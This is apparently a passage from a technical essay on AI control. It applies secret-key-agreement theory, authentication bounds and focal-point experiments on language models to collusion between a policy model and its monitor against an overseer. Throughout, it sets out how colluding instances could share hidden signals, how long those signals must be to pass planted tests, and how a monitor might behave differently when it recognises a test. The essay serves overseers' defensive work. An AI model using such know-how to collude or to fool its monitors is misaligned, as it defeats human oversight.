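The upper bound holds because open conversation cannot increase the average dependence between the two parties' views, given everything the overseer knows. Each message depends only on the sender's view, the sender's private random draws and the earlier messages, and the overseer reads every message. A shared secret key is a form of this dependence, so it cannot be longer than the I(X;Y|Z) bits that were there at the start.

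Sudan and colleagues show that, over long runs, the parties cannot raise the limit of I(X;Y|Z) bits per draw by accepting a higher fixed probability of failure or a larger fixed amount of leakage, as long as the two add up to less than 1.

### A noisy pair with a noisy overseer

Suppose that the policy and the monitor hold noisy pairs with ε = 0.1, and the overseer sees the policy's bit with an independent error of 0.2. The overseer's bit differs from the monitor's when exactly one of the two errors occurs, which has probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. The three mutual informations are

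- I(X;Y) = 1 − h(0.1) = 0.53
- I(X;Z) = 1 − h(0.2) = 0.28
- I(Y;Z) = 1 − h(0.26) = 0.17

The lower bound is 0.53 − 0.17 = 0.36 bits per pair. The upper bound is I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X) = h(0.26) − h(0.1) = 0.83 − 0.47 = 0.36 bits per pair. The bounds meet, so the capacity is 0.36 bits per pair. They always meet when the three views form a chain, meaning that the two end views depend on each other only through the middle one. The views form a chain here because the monitor and the overseer have separate noisy copies of the policy's bit.

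The rate reaches 0.36 only if the monitor sends the fingerprint. If only the policy can send messages, the rate is 0.53 − 0.28 = 0.25, and Ahlswede and Csiszár's formula for one-way communication shows that no method does better. The difference between the two rates is larger when the overseer's view is more accurate.

| Overseer's error in the policy's bit | Secret bits per pair if only the policy sends messages | Secret bits per pair if the monitor can send them too |
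|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no information) | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a simple review, the monitor returns only a verdict, and the middle column applies. If the overseer's copy of the policy's view is at least as accurate as the monitor's, the policy and monitor can share no secret key in the long run. If the monitor can write comments and the policy can revise its work, the last column applies, and the overseer needs an exact copy to rule out a key. Even at an error of 0.01, a context of 100,000 such pairs would in theory yield about 2,500 secret bits.

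Short views give a much shorter key than these rates imply. With 1,000 pairs and an overseer error of 0.2, the one-way rate implies a key of 253 bits. But the number of errors varies between runs, so the parties need a safety margin in both stages. If they want failure and leakage of at most 0.002 each, the single-run formulas in Sudan and colleagues' survey guarantee only about 50 bits. With 10,000 pairs, the formulas guarantee about 1,950 of the 2,530 bits that the rate implies.

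The parties also need enough capacity to send the fingerprint. When the overseer sees only the message, the best key rate is the number of agreed bits minus the number of bits sent. At ε = 0.1, a message of 0.21 bits per pair can yield 0.53 agreed bits, of which 0.32 are secret. Chan, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019) proved in *Multiterminal Secret Key Agreement with Nearly No Discussion* that if the message length per draw shrinks to zero, the key capacity is the same as with no message, which is zero for the noisy pair.

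### When the bounds do not meet

Outside such chains, the gap between the bounds can be wide. Maurer and Wolf (1997), in *Unconditionally secure secret key agreement and the intrinsic conditional mutual information*, consider a satellite that broadcasts random bits, which three parties receive with independent errors. Suppose the policy and the monitor each receive 20% of the bits wrongly and the overseer only 10%. Then I(X;Y) is 0.10 and both I(X;Z) and I(Y;Z) are 0.17, so the lower bound is negative and guarantees nothing. Maurer and Wolf still prove that the capacity is positive. The policy and the monitor can talk back and forth and keep only the stretches of data on which they seem to agree, which gives them an advantage over the overseer. An overseer therefore cannot rule out a key merely because its data are more accurate than theirs.

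The upper bound can also be too high. In another of Maurer and Wolf's examples, X and Y each take the values 0 to 3. Half the time they are independent fair bits, and Z reveals only whether they match. The other half of the time both equal 2 or both equal 3, and Z reveals which. Here I(X;Y) is 1.5 bits and I(X;Y|Z) is 0.5 bits, so the simple upper bound is 0.5. But if the overseer discards the information about whether the two fair bits match, X and Y are independent given what remains, so no secret key is possible. An overseer who keeps that information does at least as well, so the true capacity is zero. Maurer and Wolf generalize this to a bound called the intrinsic information, the smallest value of I(X;Y|Z′) over every Z′ the overseer could produce from Z.

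They also prove that extra information for the listener never increases the key rate. Conditional mutual information can rise when Z grows, but the rise need not mean that the parties have gained a usable secret. More logging therefore doesn't increase the key rate, provided that neither instance can read the log. If the monitor can read it, Y changes as well, and a harmless-looking random value in the log could let the monitor recover X, as in the earlier example.

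No general formula for the capacity is known, even for very small examples. *On the Source Model Key Agreement Problem* (Abin and Gohari, 2025) studies an overseer who learns only whether two bits match. For the noisy pair, the overseer then learns nothing about either bit alone, and the capacity remains the full 0.53 bits when ε is 0.1. For less symmetric pairs, the best known upper bound is still I(X;Y), but Abin and Gohari conjecture that the parties cannot reach it.

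It can be hard to tell whether the capacity is even above zero. Sudan and colleagues report that it is positive exactly when the parties can produce a single secret bit, from some number of draws, with combined failure and leakage below (3 − √5)/8, or about 0.095. This condition is difficult to check because the number of draws has no limit.

### What a complete log leaves

If the overseer stores every prompt, every file the policy reads, the seed for its random draws, and the weights, then X is part of Z. Knowing Z leaves no uncertainty about X, so I(X;Y|Z) = 0 and the secret key capacity is zero.

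Unlike the Gács–Körner theorem, this result also covers a single run. A bound in Sudan and colleagues' survey limits the key length in one run to

(I(X;Y|Z) + h(a) + h(b)) / (1 − a − b),

where a is the probability of failure and b is the leakage. With a complete log and a = b = 0.01, the limit is 0.17 bits, which is less than one bit and so no key at all. The policy and the monitor may still have thousands of bits in common, but the overseer has those bits too.

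Maurer and Wolf point out that every physical channel is noisy, so an eavesdropper on a radio signal normally has some uncertainty that the two parties can exploit. By contrast, an overseer of AI models usually supplies the inputs itself and can keep exact digital copies.

A complete record of just one instance's view is enough to make I(X;Y|Z) zero, since I(X;Y|Z) cannot exceed the overseer's uncertainty about X or its uncertainty about Y. It is also enough to log whatever makes the two views dependent. In the earlier example of two 8-bit views that overlap in a common file, logging the file alone is enough. A random seed that only one instance uses adds nothing to I(X;Y|Z), but a seed that both use must be in the log.

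Small omissions from the log can matter if both instances see what was left out. Suppose both prompts give the time to the microsecond but the log gives it only to the second. The instances then share about 20 random bits that the overseer lacks, and they can use them without exchanging a message. Similarly, if the log redacts a 128-bit access token for security but both instances can read it, they share a 128-bit secret key.

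Random gaps are less harmful when they affect only the overseer's record of one view. If the overseer misses a random 5% of the policy's bits in a noisy pair with ε = 0.1, the capacity is 5% of 0.53, or 0.027 bits per pair. When the overseer records both views, it can sometimes miss a few draws and the capacity still stays at zero. In *Coding for Positive Rate in the Source Model Key Agreement Problem*, Gohari, Günlü and Kramer (2017) look for the highest rate of random erasures in a listener's record at which the capacity is still zero. They find the exact threshold for cases where either party's symbols are binary.

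### Having the data and reading it

The argument for complete logging assumes that the overseer can work out everything its records determine. Zimand distinguishes two kinds of secrecy that this assumption conflates. Information-theoretic secrecy means that the listener's data do not determine the key, so no amount of computation can recover it. Computational secrecy means that the data do determine the key, but finding it would take more time or memory than the listener has. Complete logging removes information-theoretic secrecy but not computational secrecy.

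Two parties can use cryptography to agree publicly on a key that stays hidden from an overseer with limited computation, although the security of these methods depends on unproven assumptions.

A convention that two copies of a model carry in their weights could be hard to find even if it involves no deliberate cryptography. The overseer can reproduce an output exactly by rerunning the policy on the logged prompt with the same seed, but still not know which feature of that output makes the monitor pass it.

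No later analysis of a log can recover a 128-bit token that is missing from it. If the log is complete, however, the overseer can return to it with better tools or more computing power, and a convention that was unreadable this year might be readable next year. Logging is therefore useful even when nobody can yet interpret everything in the log.

Two instances that have not prepared together may not know how their views are related, which most methods for key agreement require. Zimand removes this requirement by measuring information with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, under a limit on the program's memory. The resulting key looks random to a listener who has heard the conversation and has limited memory. But the two parties need more memory than the listener is allowed, so the guarantee does not apply to an overseer with at least as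 much memory as they have. Sudan and colleagues mention another method for parties who do not know the distribution of their views. It comes close to capacity over long runs, but the number of rounds grows with the square root of the number of draws, which is far more than most code reviews allow.

### Secret correlation in repeated games

Game theorists have studied the related problem of how well players can do against an opponent who watches them. In matching pennies, a simple case, Alice and Bob each choose 0 or 1, and Alice gets one point if the choices match and nothing otherwise. If Bob can predict Alice's choice, he chooses the opposite and she gets nothing, but if she chooses by tossing a fair coin, she averages half a point whatever he does.

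Valizadeh and Gohari (2017), in *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy*, limit Alice's supply of randomness. In each round she sees a new symbol X from a random source, and has no other way to randomise, while Bob sees a correlated symbol Z. Let J(h) be the highest payoff that Alice can guarantee in one round if her choice has an entropy of at most h bits. Let J_cav be the smallest concave function that is nowhere below J, which allows her to use more randomness in some rounds than in others. Valizadeh and Gohari prove that over a long game she can guarantee an average payoff of

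J_cav(H(X|Z)),

and no more. Her guarantee depends only on how uncertain her source remains to Bob.

In matching pennies, J_cav(h) = h/2. With 0.6 bits per round, for example, Alice can toss a fair coin in 60% of the rounds, play predictably in the rest and average 0.3 points. Now suppose her source produces fair bits and Bob sees each one with probability α. The conditional entropy is 1 − α, so she can guarantee (1 − α)/2 points per round, or 0.3 if 40% of the bits leak. She does not need to know which bits leaked, because hashing mixes the exposed bits with the others, as in privacy amplification. Valizadeh and Gohari's proof uses the same technique.

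A policy and a monitor are more like a team than a single player. Suppose two teammates score when they choose the same side of a coin and their opponent chooses the other side. If the teammates each toss a coin independently, they score 25% of the time. A shared secret random bit raises this to 50%, because they always match and the opponent can only guess. *Secret Correlation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Gossner and Tomala, 2007) studies what a team can guarantee when it starts without shared secret randomness. The teammates see each other's past moves exactly, but the opponent sees them only through noise, so past moves become a source of shared secret randomness for later rounds.

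Valizadeh and Gohari give a simpler form of the result. In each phase R of the game, the team uses some shared secret randomness Q to choose its moves A, and the opponent sees a noisy signal S of those moves. The highest average payoff that the team can guarantee is the maximum over all plans that satisfy

H(Q, A | S, R) ≥ H(Q | R),

where each teammate's move must be independent of the others' once Q is known. The right-hand side is the secret randomness that the team uses up in a round. The left-hand side is what it knows afterwards and the opponent does not. Over a long game, the team cannot use more secret randomness than its own moves replace. It may therefore have to accept a lower payoff in some rounds to create secrets for later ones. Gossner, Laraki and Tomala (2009), in *Informationally optimal correlation*, work out the best plans when two teammates have two possible moves each.

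If the opponent sees every move exactly, the condition can hold only when the moves do not depend on Q, so the team can do no better than independent play. An overseer with a complete log is in the same position as this opponent. Near-perfect observation is often almost as effective in these games. Gossner and Hörner (2006), in *When is the individually rational payoff in a repeated game equal to...*, show that, under a technical condition on the signals, monitoring that nearly removes the possibility of secret correlation also nearly removes its benefit.

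That result concerns average payoffs over a long game, so it is less reassuring when one success is enough. A rate of 0.025 secret bits per symbol would barely change a team's average score, but a policy that needs to get one piece of bad work past its monitor could save up those bits and use them all at once. Saving them requires memory, and the teammates in these games remember every past round. Separate instances start each task with a fresh context, so they can build up secrets across tasks only if something carries the history forward, such as a file that both can read and the overseer does not log.

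## Do copies of one model need shared randomness at all?

Two copies of a model can agree without sharing any random bits if they follow the same fixed convention, such as always saying "rose" when someone asks for a flower. The limits discussed so far count only random bits, and a fixed convention contains none, so Bogdanov and Mossel's limit does not rule out this kind of agreement.

Measures of dependence do not detect this kind of agreement either. Suppose each copy independently says "rose" 90% of the time and "lily" otherwise. Their answers match 82% of the time because the same weights give the copies the same preferences, but the mutual information and the maximal correlation between the answers are both zero.

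### Focal points and match probability

The economist Thomas Schelling described this kind of agreement between people in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Two strangers who have to meet in a city but cannot talk beforehand may both go to the main railway station at noon because that choice stands out. Such a choice is called a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two players who each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if the numbers match. Random choices would match 1% of the time, but people often choose 1, 50 or 100.

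The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), called the quality of standing out salience. He noted that precedent makes an option stand out because others have visibly chosen it before. Later economists distinguished three kinds of salience. An option has primary salience if it is the first to come to a player's mind, secondary salience if the player expects it to come to the other player's mind, and Schelling salience if some simple rule singles it out, even if few people would think of it first.

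The match probability measures how strong a focal point is. If two copies choose independently, and each picks option i with probability pᵢ, they make the same choice with probability

M = Σ pᵢ².

Two different models that choose option i with probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ match with probability M = Σ pᵢqᵢ. In bits, this is −log₂ M, which is 0 if the choice is always the same and log₂ n if n options are equally likely, so fewer bits mean easier agreement. For two copies of one model, information theorists call −log₂ M the collision entropy.

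### How often copies make the same choice

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, put 12 open questions to 16 language models and 301 people. The questions asked for any city, colour, flower, positive number and so on. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, some had to match an unknown partner's answer, and others had to give a different answer from their partner's. Each model answered each question 50 times under each instruction, in separate runs with no shared memory.

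When they tried to match, two copies of the same model gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two people. Two people matched about as often as if each had picked at random from 3.2 equally likely answers (about 1.7 bits). The equivalent number for two copies is 1.4 (about 0.5 bits).

| Instruction | Copies of one model | Different models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 58% (0.8 bits) | 36% (1.5 bits) | 14% (2.8 bits) |
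| Match your partner | 72% (0.5 bits) | 52% (0.9 bits) | 31% (1.7 bits) |
| Differ from your partner | 27% (1.9 bits) | 8% (3.6 bits) | 4% (4.6 bits) |

These figures are averages over very different topics. When the 16 models tried to match, 98% of their answers about car manufacturers were Toyota, so two random answers matched about 96% of the time (0.06 bits). Their five most common answers about diseases had shares of 33%, 18%, 16%, 15% and 11%, so two random answers matched only about 20% of the time (2.3 bits). The average of these two probabilities, 58%, converts to 0.8 bits, but the average of the two bit values is 1.2. Converting an average match rate to bits therefore understates how many bits a typical question has. For an overseer, the easiest topics matter more than the average, because one reliable convention may be enough for collusion.

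Agreement also varied by model, from 40% for a small DeepSeek model to 92% for Gemma 3 27B. Gemma gave the same answer as its copy 93% of the time even when the two were supposed to differ.

Most of this agreement is habit, since copies matched 58% of the time even when they had no reason to. But some of it comes from reasoning about the partner. When the models only had to name a positive number, their most common answers were 7 (37%) and 42 (33%), and only 6% of answers were 1. When they had to match, 79% of answers were 1. Their written reasoning also shifted towards what a partner would expect and which option was unique.

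Aharon and colleagues report results less favourable to the models. They tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people, 14 from Amsterdam and 14 from Nottingham. They asked each question 90 times, in three random orders of the options. Their score multiplies the match probability by the number of options, so random choice scores 1.

| Average score when trying to match | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
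|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam questions | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham questions | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three families, people matched each other clearly more often than the models did on the Nottingham questions. One question offered a choice of champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing as a prize. Nearly all the people chose money and they scored 4.33 out of 5, so two of them matched 87% of the time (0.2 bits). The models split their choices, often preferring chocolate, and matched 54% of the time (0.9 bits).

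More reasoning did not help, and sometimes lowered the scores. One model often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option in the list, which is a poor convention when the partner may see the options in another order. A policy and its monitor could have the same problem if their convention depends on the layout of a prompt that only one of them sees.

*More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) tested agreement in free text, where the number of possible choices is practically unlimited. Between 2 and 128 copies of a model took the same four-question quiz, and each copy's private notes had the answers to only two of the questions. The copies could read and edit a shared wiki, but it had no search function or list of pages, so a copy had to guess the exact page title to find another copy's notes. The prompt forbade sharing answers and did not mention that the other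 participants were copies.

After the researchers replaced the name of the US state in each question with a placeholder, two copies of Qwen3-8B chose the same title with probability 0.30 (1.7 bits). For Gemma 3 27B, the probability was 0.64 (0.6 bits), because Gemma used only two titles, one 76% of the time and the other 24% (0.76² + 0.24² ≈ 0.64).

Averaged over five models, a copy that lacked an answer gave the correct one after reading another copy's page in 17% of cases with 2 copies and 56% with 128. The rate rises with group size because larger groups contain more copies that know the answer, and only one of them needs to have posted it under the title the reader tries. With 128 copies the rate ranged from 13% to 93% across models, largely because some models rarely posted anything, and a strong focal point is of little use to a policy that does not act on it.

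### From the same choice to the same code

In these experiments, all copies had nearly the same prompt and made the same kind of choice. A policy and a monitor have different prompts and different jobs, so they need to agree on a small code, which may be harder than agreeing on a number.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) studies whether models can do this without preparation. In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog and can switch a light on or leave it off. Bob sees the light and guesses the animal. Both players gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can also give up 5 points to show Bob the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. Without a shared convention, using the light earns an average of 0 points. It beats showing Bob the animal only if he interprets the light correctly more than 75% of the time.

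Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for a cat, though its reasoning included the point that neither convention was inherently better. This convention worked when Gemini played with itself, but GPT-5.2, playing Bob, described "on" as naturally meaning a dog. Pairs of different models scored well below the 5 points that the safe option guarantees.

Copies of the same model did not always do better. Several models playing Alice switched the light on whatever the animal was, so the light carried no information. Hayler and colleagues then told the models that they were playing with an identical copy. The models generally coordinated worse, although this information should help a model that has a stable idea of the natural convention. Once told, GPT-5.2 took the safe option about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise always switched the light on. In Ballestero and colleagues' matching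 task, the same kind of information raised agreement by only 1.7 percentage points.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found more success with copies that knew they were playing copies. The study tested 13 models on games in which each player moves once, without communicating. The benchmark was the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. The two commercially hosted models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat this benchmark in most two-player games, and Gemini reached the best possible joint result in five of the seven types of game. A copy can predict its partner in such games by working out what it would do itself.

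The 11 smaller open models had mixed results, and several did very badly when the players had to choose different actions. Identical reasoning helps two copies match but gives them no way to decide which should deviate. This matters less for a policy and a monitor, because their jobs already differ. The open models also did much worse in teams, and Sinishaw and colleagues did not test the hosted models there.

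The experiment closest to a policy and its monitor is a word game in *For Your Eyes Only* (Shirnin and Kudelya, 2026). One instance of a model describes two words, and a separate instance of the same model must work out which is the target. The paper tested seven models from four families on 300 word pairs. A pair counted as a success only if the second instance picked the target correctly both before and after the two words swapped roles, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

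When the first instance had to avoid obvious hints, and a simple checking model screened its descriptions, success ranged from about 5% to 92%. Two models fell below chance, partly because flagged or unfinished descriptions counted as failures. The top score shows that some models can agree on a code with no shared random input and no training for the task. A determined overseer might still detect the hidden signals, since the checking model did not search for them.

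An overseer cannot infer from a model's general ability how well its copies will coordinate. Tan and colleagues compared 14 models in groups of 16 and found that more capable models did not share more answers. Sinishaw and colleagues found no consistent effect of size among the open models, although the two hosted models did best overall. In Hayler and colleagues' game, some small models took the safe option while larger ones invented conventions. More reasoning made the newer Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 more likely to choose safely, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol chose safely far less often than GPT-5.2.

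### Can the overseer learn the convention by running the model?

Both copies share any convention fixed by their weights, but it is not secret from an overseer who can run the same weights. Suppose the monitor's only information is its weights and a prompt that the overseer wrote. The overseer can give the same prompt to another copy, which will make each choice with exactly the same probability as the monitor. If the monitor matches the policy's choice 72% of the time, so will the overseer's copy.

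The overseer can also run its copy many times, while the real monitor usually gets one attempt. A choice that the monitor makes 30% of the time has a 97% chance of appearing at least once in ten runs. The more reliably the copies choose a focal point, the more useful it is for collusion, and the more often the overseer will see it when sampling in the right situation.

Simulation is much safer than relying on human intuition, because models and people find different things salient. One of the Nottingham questions offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. When people had to guess or match a partner's choice, they mostly chose 2000. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime in the list. An overseer who looked only for conventions that seem natural to people could easily miss this one.

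But a verdict of "pass" doesn't show whether the monitor judged the work sound or recognised a signal in it. To find out, the overseer has to change the input, for example by removing a suspicious feature from bad work and checking whether the monitor still passes it. Without a good guess at the feature, the convention may remain computationally secret even though the overseer has all the data.

The model might also recognise a changed input as a test, because its file names, dates or kind of mistake may differ from those in real work. A misaligned monitor could then flag everything during tests and follow the convention only in real use. If it mistakenly follows the convention in 1% of tests, 300 independent tests will reveal the convention with a probability of about 95%. If it never makes this mistake, repeating the same kind of test will not help. An exact replay avoids the problem because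 a copy given the same input cannot tell the replay from the original.

Models change their conventions when the prompt changes, even when they have no apparent intention to mislead a tester. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, an overseer who only asked the models for a number would have concluded that 7 and 42 were the focal points and missed the 1 that they used when they needed to match. Hayler and colleagues changed the behaviour of several models by renaming the two signals as a red and a blue light, or by translating the game into German, without changing the payoffs.

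The rule against sharing answers had a particularly strong effect on Claude Opus 4.6 in Tan and colleagues' quiz. Its copies settled on a single page title in 55% of the possible cases without the rule, but never used each other's answers when the rule was in the prompt. A test that included the rule would therefore have missed their ability to find the same title.

The same study gives some reason for optimism about simulation. It used the behaviour of pairs to predict how often copies would use each other's answers in larger groups. For groups of up to 16 copies of one model, the predictions were typically within 2 percentage points of the measured rates. With 64 and 128 copies, the typical error rose to 7 points, and copies of most models used each other's answers more often than predicted.

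Gemma's copies were more likely to post in large groups partly because they read pages on which many others had already posted. When the researchers planted such a page in a game with only two copies, the posting rate rose from 20% to 63%. Small tests can therefore predict behaviour in a larger system only if the contexts are similar. An overseer who tests a monitor with an empty context may misjudge how it will behave when it can read notes left by earlier instances.

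### What changes if the monitor is a different model?

Focal points are usually weaker between different models than between copies of one model, sometimes much weaker. Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 27B chose the same wiki title with probability 0.054 (4.2 bits), compared with 0.30 for two copies of Qwen and 0.64 for two copies of Gemma. Qwen's most common title, which made up 51% of its choices, was one Gemma never chose. Different models also coordinated less well than copies in Shirnin and Kudelya's word game.

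A short calculation gives a general limit. Since Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² cannot be negative, expanding the square gives

Σ pᵢqᵢ ≤ ½ (Σ pᵢ² + Σ qᵢ²).

The match probability between two models therefore cannot exceed the average of the match probabilities within each model. Tan and colleagues used this to explain why mixed groups do worse. Two random members of a large group that is half Qwen and half Gemma choose the same title about 26% of the time, while the average for the two unmixed groups is 47%. Copies of each model mostly found pages written by copies of the same model, so the mixed group behaved rather like two smaller groups. In all 11 mixtures of these two models, copies used each other's answers less often than the weighted average for the unmixed groups. For evenly split groups, the shortfall was 15 percentage points with 4 copies and 6 points with 16.

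But this limit does not guarantee that replacing a copy with a different model will reduce agreement. Suppose the policy chooses option A 60% of the time and option B 40% of the time. A copy of the policy would match it 52% of the time, while a different model that always chooses A would match it 60% of the time. An overseer who wants less agreement should therefore measure how often the two models agree in a situation that resembles their real work.

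Different models can also agree quite often. In Ballestero and colleagues' matching task, they matched each other far more often than people did. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and the most famous city or the first positive number is an obvious choice for nearly all of them.

A policy that knows something about its monitor may also be able to adapt to it. When Aharon and colleagues told models that they came from Nottingham and that their partner was a person from the same city, the average matching score on the Nottingham questions rose from 2.50 to 2.66 for Llama models and from 2.14 to 2.31 for Qwen models. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, however, telling models that their partner was a person barely changed how often copies agreed. Hiding the monitor's identity from the policy is an easy precaution, but there is little evidence on how much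 it would help against a policy that is trying to collude.

Using a different model as the monitor can also make simulation harder. If the overseer can run both models exactly as deployed, it can sample each one's choices and compare them. If another company hosts the monitor, the overseer may be unable to fix the random seed or keep using the same version of the model. In that case, using a different model still weakens the focal points between policy and monitor, but the overseer is less able to discover the ones that remain.

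## How many bits does a coordinating signal need?

The monitor's verdict is a single bit, pass or flag. If nobody checks the monitor, the policy doesn't need to send it a signal, because the monitor can pass everything. Signal length matters once the overseer tests the monitor with work the overseer already knows is bad. To get through 1,000 such tests and still pass the policy's bad work, the two models need a signal of about 10 bits. Reducing the available bits may not reduce the harm, because colluding models can use a very small capacity for the one thing that matters most.

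### What planted test cases demand

An overseer can learn little from the overall flag rate. In the Codex snapshot described earlier, the reviewer denied 7 of 720 requests, and a reviewer that denied 1% of requests at random would have had much the same total. Collusion is harder to hide when the overseer plants work with a known fault among the real outputs and checks whether the monitor flags it. The policy did not mark this work, so it contains the coordinating signal only by accident. A colluding monitor must flag bad work without the signal and pass bad work with it, so the signal has to be rare in outputs that the policy did not mark.

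Let β be the probability that the monitor mistakes an unmarked output for a marked one. If an honest monitor would catch every planted fault, a colluding monitor fails a test only when it mistakes the unmarked fault for a marked one and lets it through, so it passes N tests with probability (1 − β)^N. For an even chance of passing 1,000 tests, β must be about 1 in 1,440, or 10.5 bits. For a million tests, it must be about 1 in 1.44 million, or 20.5 bits. The overseer must therefore run a thousand times as many tests to make the colluders find ten more bits. Planted cases can rule out a very short signal, but the number needed doubles with each additional bit.

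Collusion is harder to detect when honest monitors also make mistakes. Suppose an honest monitor misses 5% of planted faults. A colluding one with β = 1/1,000 would miss about 5.1%, and the overseer would need nearly half a million tests before that difference reached three standard deviations. With β = 1/100 about 4,700 tests are enough, and with β = 1/20 about 190. An overseer who can run a few thousand tests therefore forces the colluders to use about 7 bits rather than 10. The overseer also needs a reliable estimate of the honest miss rate, which it cannot get from the suspected monitor.

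The planted cases must also look like real work. Suppose some feature appears in every real output but in only one planted case in 32. A monitor that sees this feature has 5 bits of evidence that the output is real before the policy adds anything, so the signal only has to supply the remaining bits. A monitor that could recognise every planted case would need no signal.

### The authentication bound

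Like the monitor, the receiver of a secret message must decide whether the message really comes from its partner. Simmons (1985), in *Authentication Theory/Coding Theory*, treated this as a game. A transmitter and a receiver share a secret rule that determines which messages the receiver will accept. An opponent knows all the possible rules but not which one is in use. The opponent can impersonate the transmitter by sending its own message, or intercept a genuine message and substitute another. In Simmons's smallest example, there are four rules and four messages, and the receiver accepts two of the messages under each rule, so an impersonator succeeds half the time.

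The usual aim is to protect the transmitter and receiver from an opponent. In collusion, the policy is the transmitter, the monitor is the receiver and the overseer is the opponent, so the aim is to help the opponent. A planted test case is an attempt to forge the policy's signal, and the overseer gains evidence of collusion if the monitor accepts it.

*Information-Theoretic Cryptography* (Maurer, 1999) gives the bound for a receiver that never rejects a genuine message. The best impersonation then succeeds with probability at least 2^(−I), where I is the mutual information between the message and the secret key. In Simmons's example, a message gives one bit of information about the rule, so the bound is one half, which equals the impersonator's success rate. *Authentication over Noisy Channels* (2008) explains that the bound holds because a message must contain enough information about the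 key to convince the receiver.

*Authentication theory and hypothesis testing* (Maurer, 2000) later derived such bounds by treating authentication as a hypothesis test, in which the receiver decides whether a message was produced with the receiver's key or by someone who didn't know it. The result closest to the noisy pair is in *Coding Theorems for a (2,2)-Threshold Scheme with Detectability of Impersonation Attacks* (Iwamoto, Koga and Yamamoto, 2010). There, a dealer splits a secret into two correlated shares, and a forger who has seen neither tries to pass off a fake share as genuine.

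Their proof applies to any test the receiver might use. Let α be the probability that the receiver rejects a genuine pair of shares.

1. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average, over genuine pairs, of the logarithm of how much more probable each pair is when it is genuine than when its two halves are unrelated.
2. Group all the pairs that the receiver accepts into one outcome, and all the pairs it rejects into another. Grouping can only lose information.
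3. The two outcomes have probabilities 1 − α and α for genuine pairs, and β and 1 − β for unrelated ones. Comparing these probabilities gives, after dropping a small term,

I(X;Y) ≥ (1 − α) log₂(1/β) − h(α).

If the receiver misses nothing, α is 0 and the inequality becomes β ≥ 2^(−I). Iwamoto and colleagues also prove that this limit is attainable over long runs. The lowest achievable false-acceptance probability is multiplied by 2^(−I) for every symbol, where I is now the mutual information per symbol. The receiver can reach that rate by checking whether the two shares look typical of a genuine pair.

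Iwamoto and colleagues wrote about secret sharing. Applying their theorem to AI oversight, with X as the policy's mark and Y as the monitor's view, is an inference from the theorem, not a result they state.

Keeping β below 1 in 1,000 then takes about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000) of information between the mark and the monitor's view. A less reliable mark needs fewer bits. If the monitor may miss a tenth of the marks, 8.5 bits satisfy the bound, and if it may miss half, 4 bits do. But each time the monitor misses a mark, it flags a piece of the policy's bad work, which the overseer can then examine.

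### How noise lengthens the mark

A noisy pair has 1 − h(ε) bits of mutual information, so the mark needs at least 10/(1 − h(ε)) symbols. The last column of the table gives the length at which a simple test works well. In that test, the monitor compares the mark with its own bits and accepts the mark if few enough of them differ.

| Noise ε | Information per symbol (bits) | Minimum symbols for β below 1/1,000 | Symbols at which counting also recognises 99% of marks |
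|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 19 | 35 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 53 | about 110 |
| 0.4 | 0.03 | 344 | about 720 |

The minimum assumes that the monitor misses no marks. Noise can produce any combination of bits, so the monitor could guarantee this only by accepting everything. Allowing it to miss 1% of marks lowers the minimum by only about 2%. The rest of the gap between the two columns exists because short marks cannot reach the long-run rate. At ε = 0.1, the monitor would recognize a 19-symbol mark with β below 1/1,000 only about 71% of the time.

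This test works without exact agreement between the two parties. With 35 symbols at ε = 0.1, the monitor accepts up to 8 differences and so recognises 99.4% of genuine marks while accepting 0.09% of unrelated ones. The two could produce an identical random 35-bit string at most 7% of the time, by the earlier limit on exact agreement.

*Information-Theoretically Secure Secret-Key Agreement by NOT Authenticated Public Discussion* (Maurer, 1997) uses the same principle. The receiver accepts a message if the accompanying bits agree with its own copy about as often as the sender's bits should. If a forger's bits agree less often, the probability of a successful forgery falls exponentially with the number of bits.

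However, a monitor that tolerates noise also accepts more strings by accident. In this example, it would accept about 32 million of the 34 billion possible 35-bit strings. Simmons describes coding theory and authentication theory as duals. An error-correcting code groups the likely distortions of a message closely around the original, while an authentication scheme spreads the opponent's best forgeries as evenly as possible over all messages. A mark has to be longer if it must both survive noise and not appear by accident.

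More noise requires longer marks, but no noise level below ε = 0.5 rules them out. Close to ε = 0.5, the information per symbol is roughly 2.9 × (0.5 − ε)², so halving the distance to 0.5 quadruples the required length. At ε = 0.49, where the bits match only 51% of the time, a mark needs at least about 35,000 symbols. That is too long for a short answer, but it might fit in a large codebase. An overseer who relied on the Gács–Körner theorem would miss this possibility, because under that theorem any noise at all makes the common information zero.

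### Rarity without shared randomness

The bound counts random bits shared by the two views. If the policy and the monitor rely on a fixed convention, such as a focal point, then I = 0 and the bound implies that a forger always succeeds. This is correct when the overseer knows the convention, because it can add the same feature to its own planted cases.

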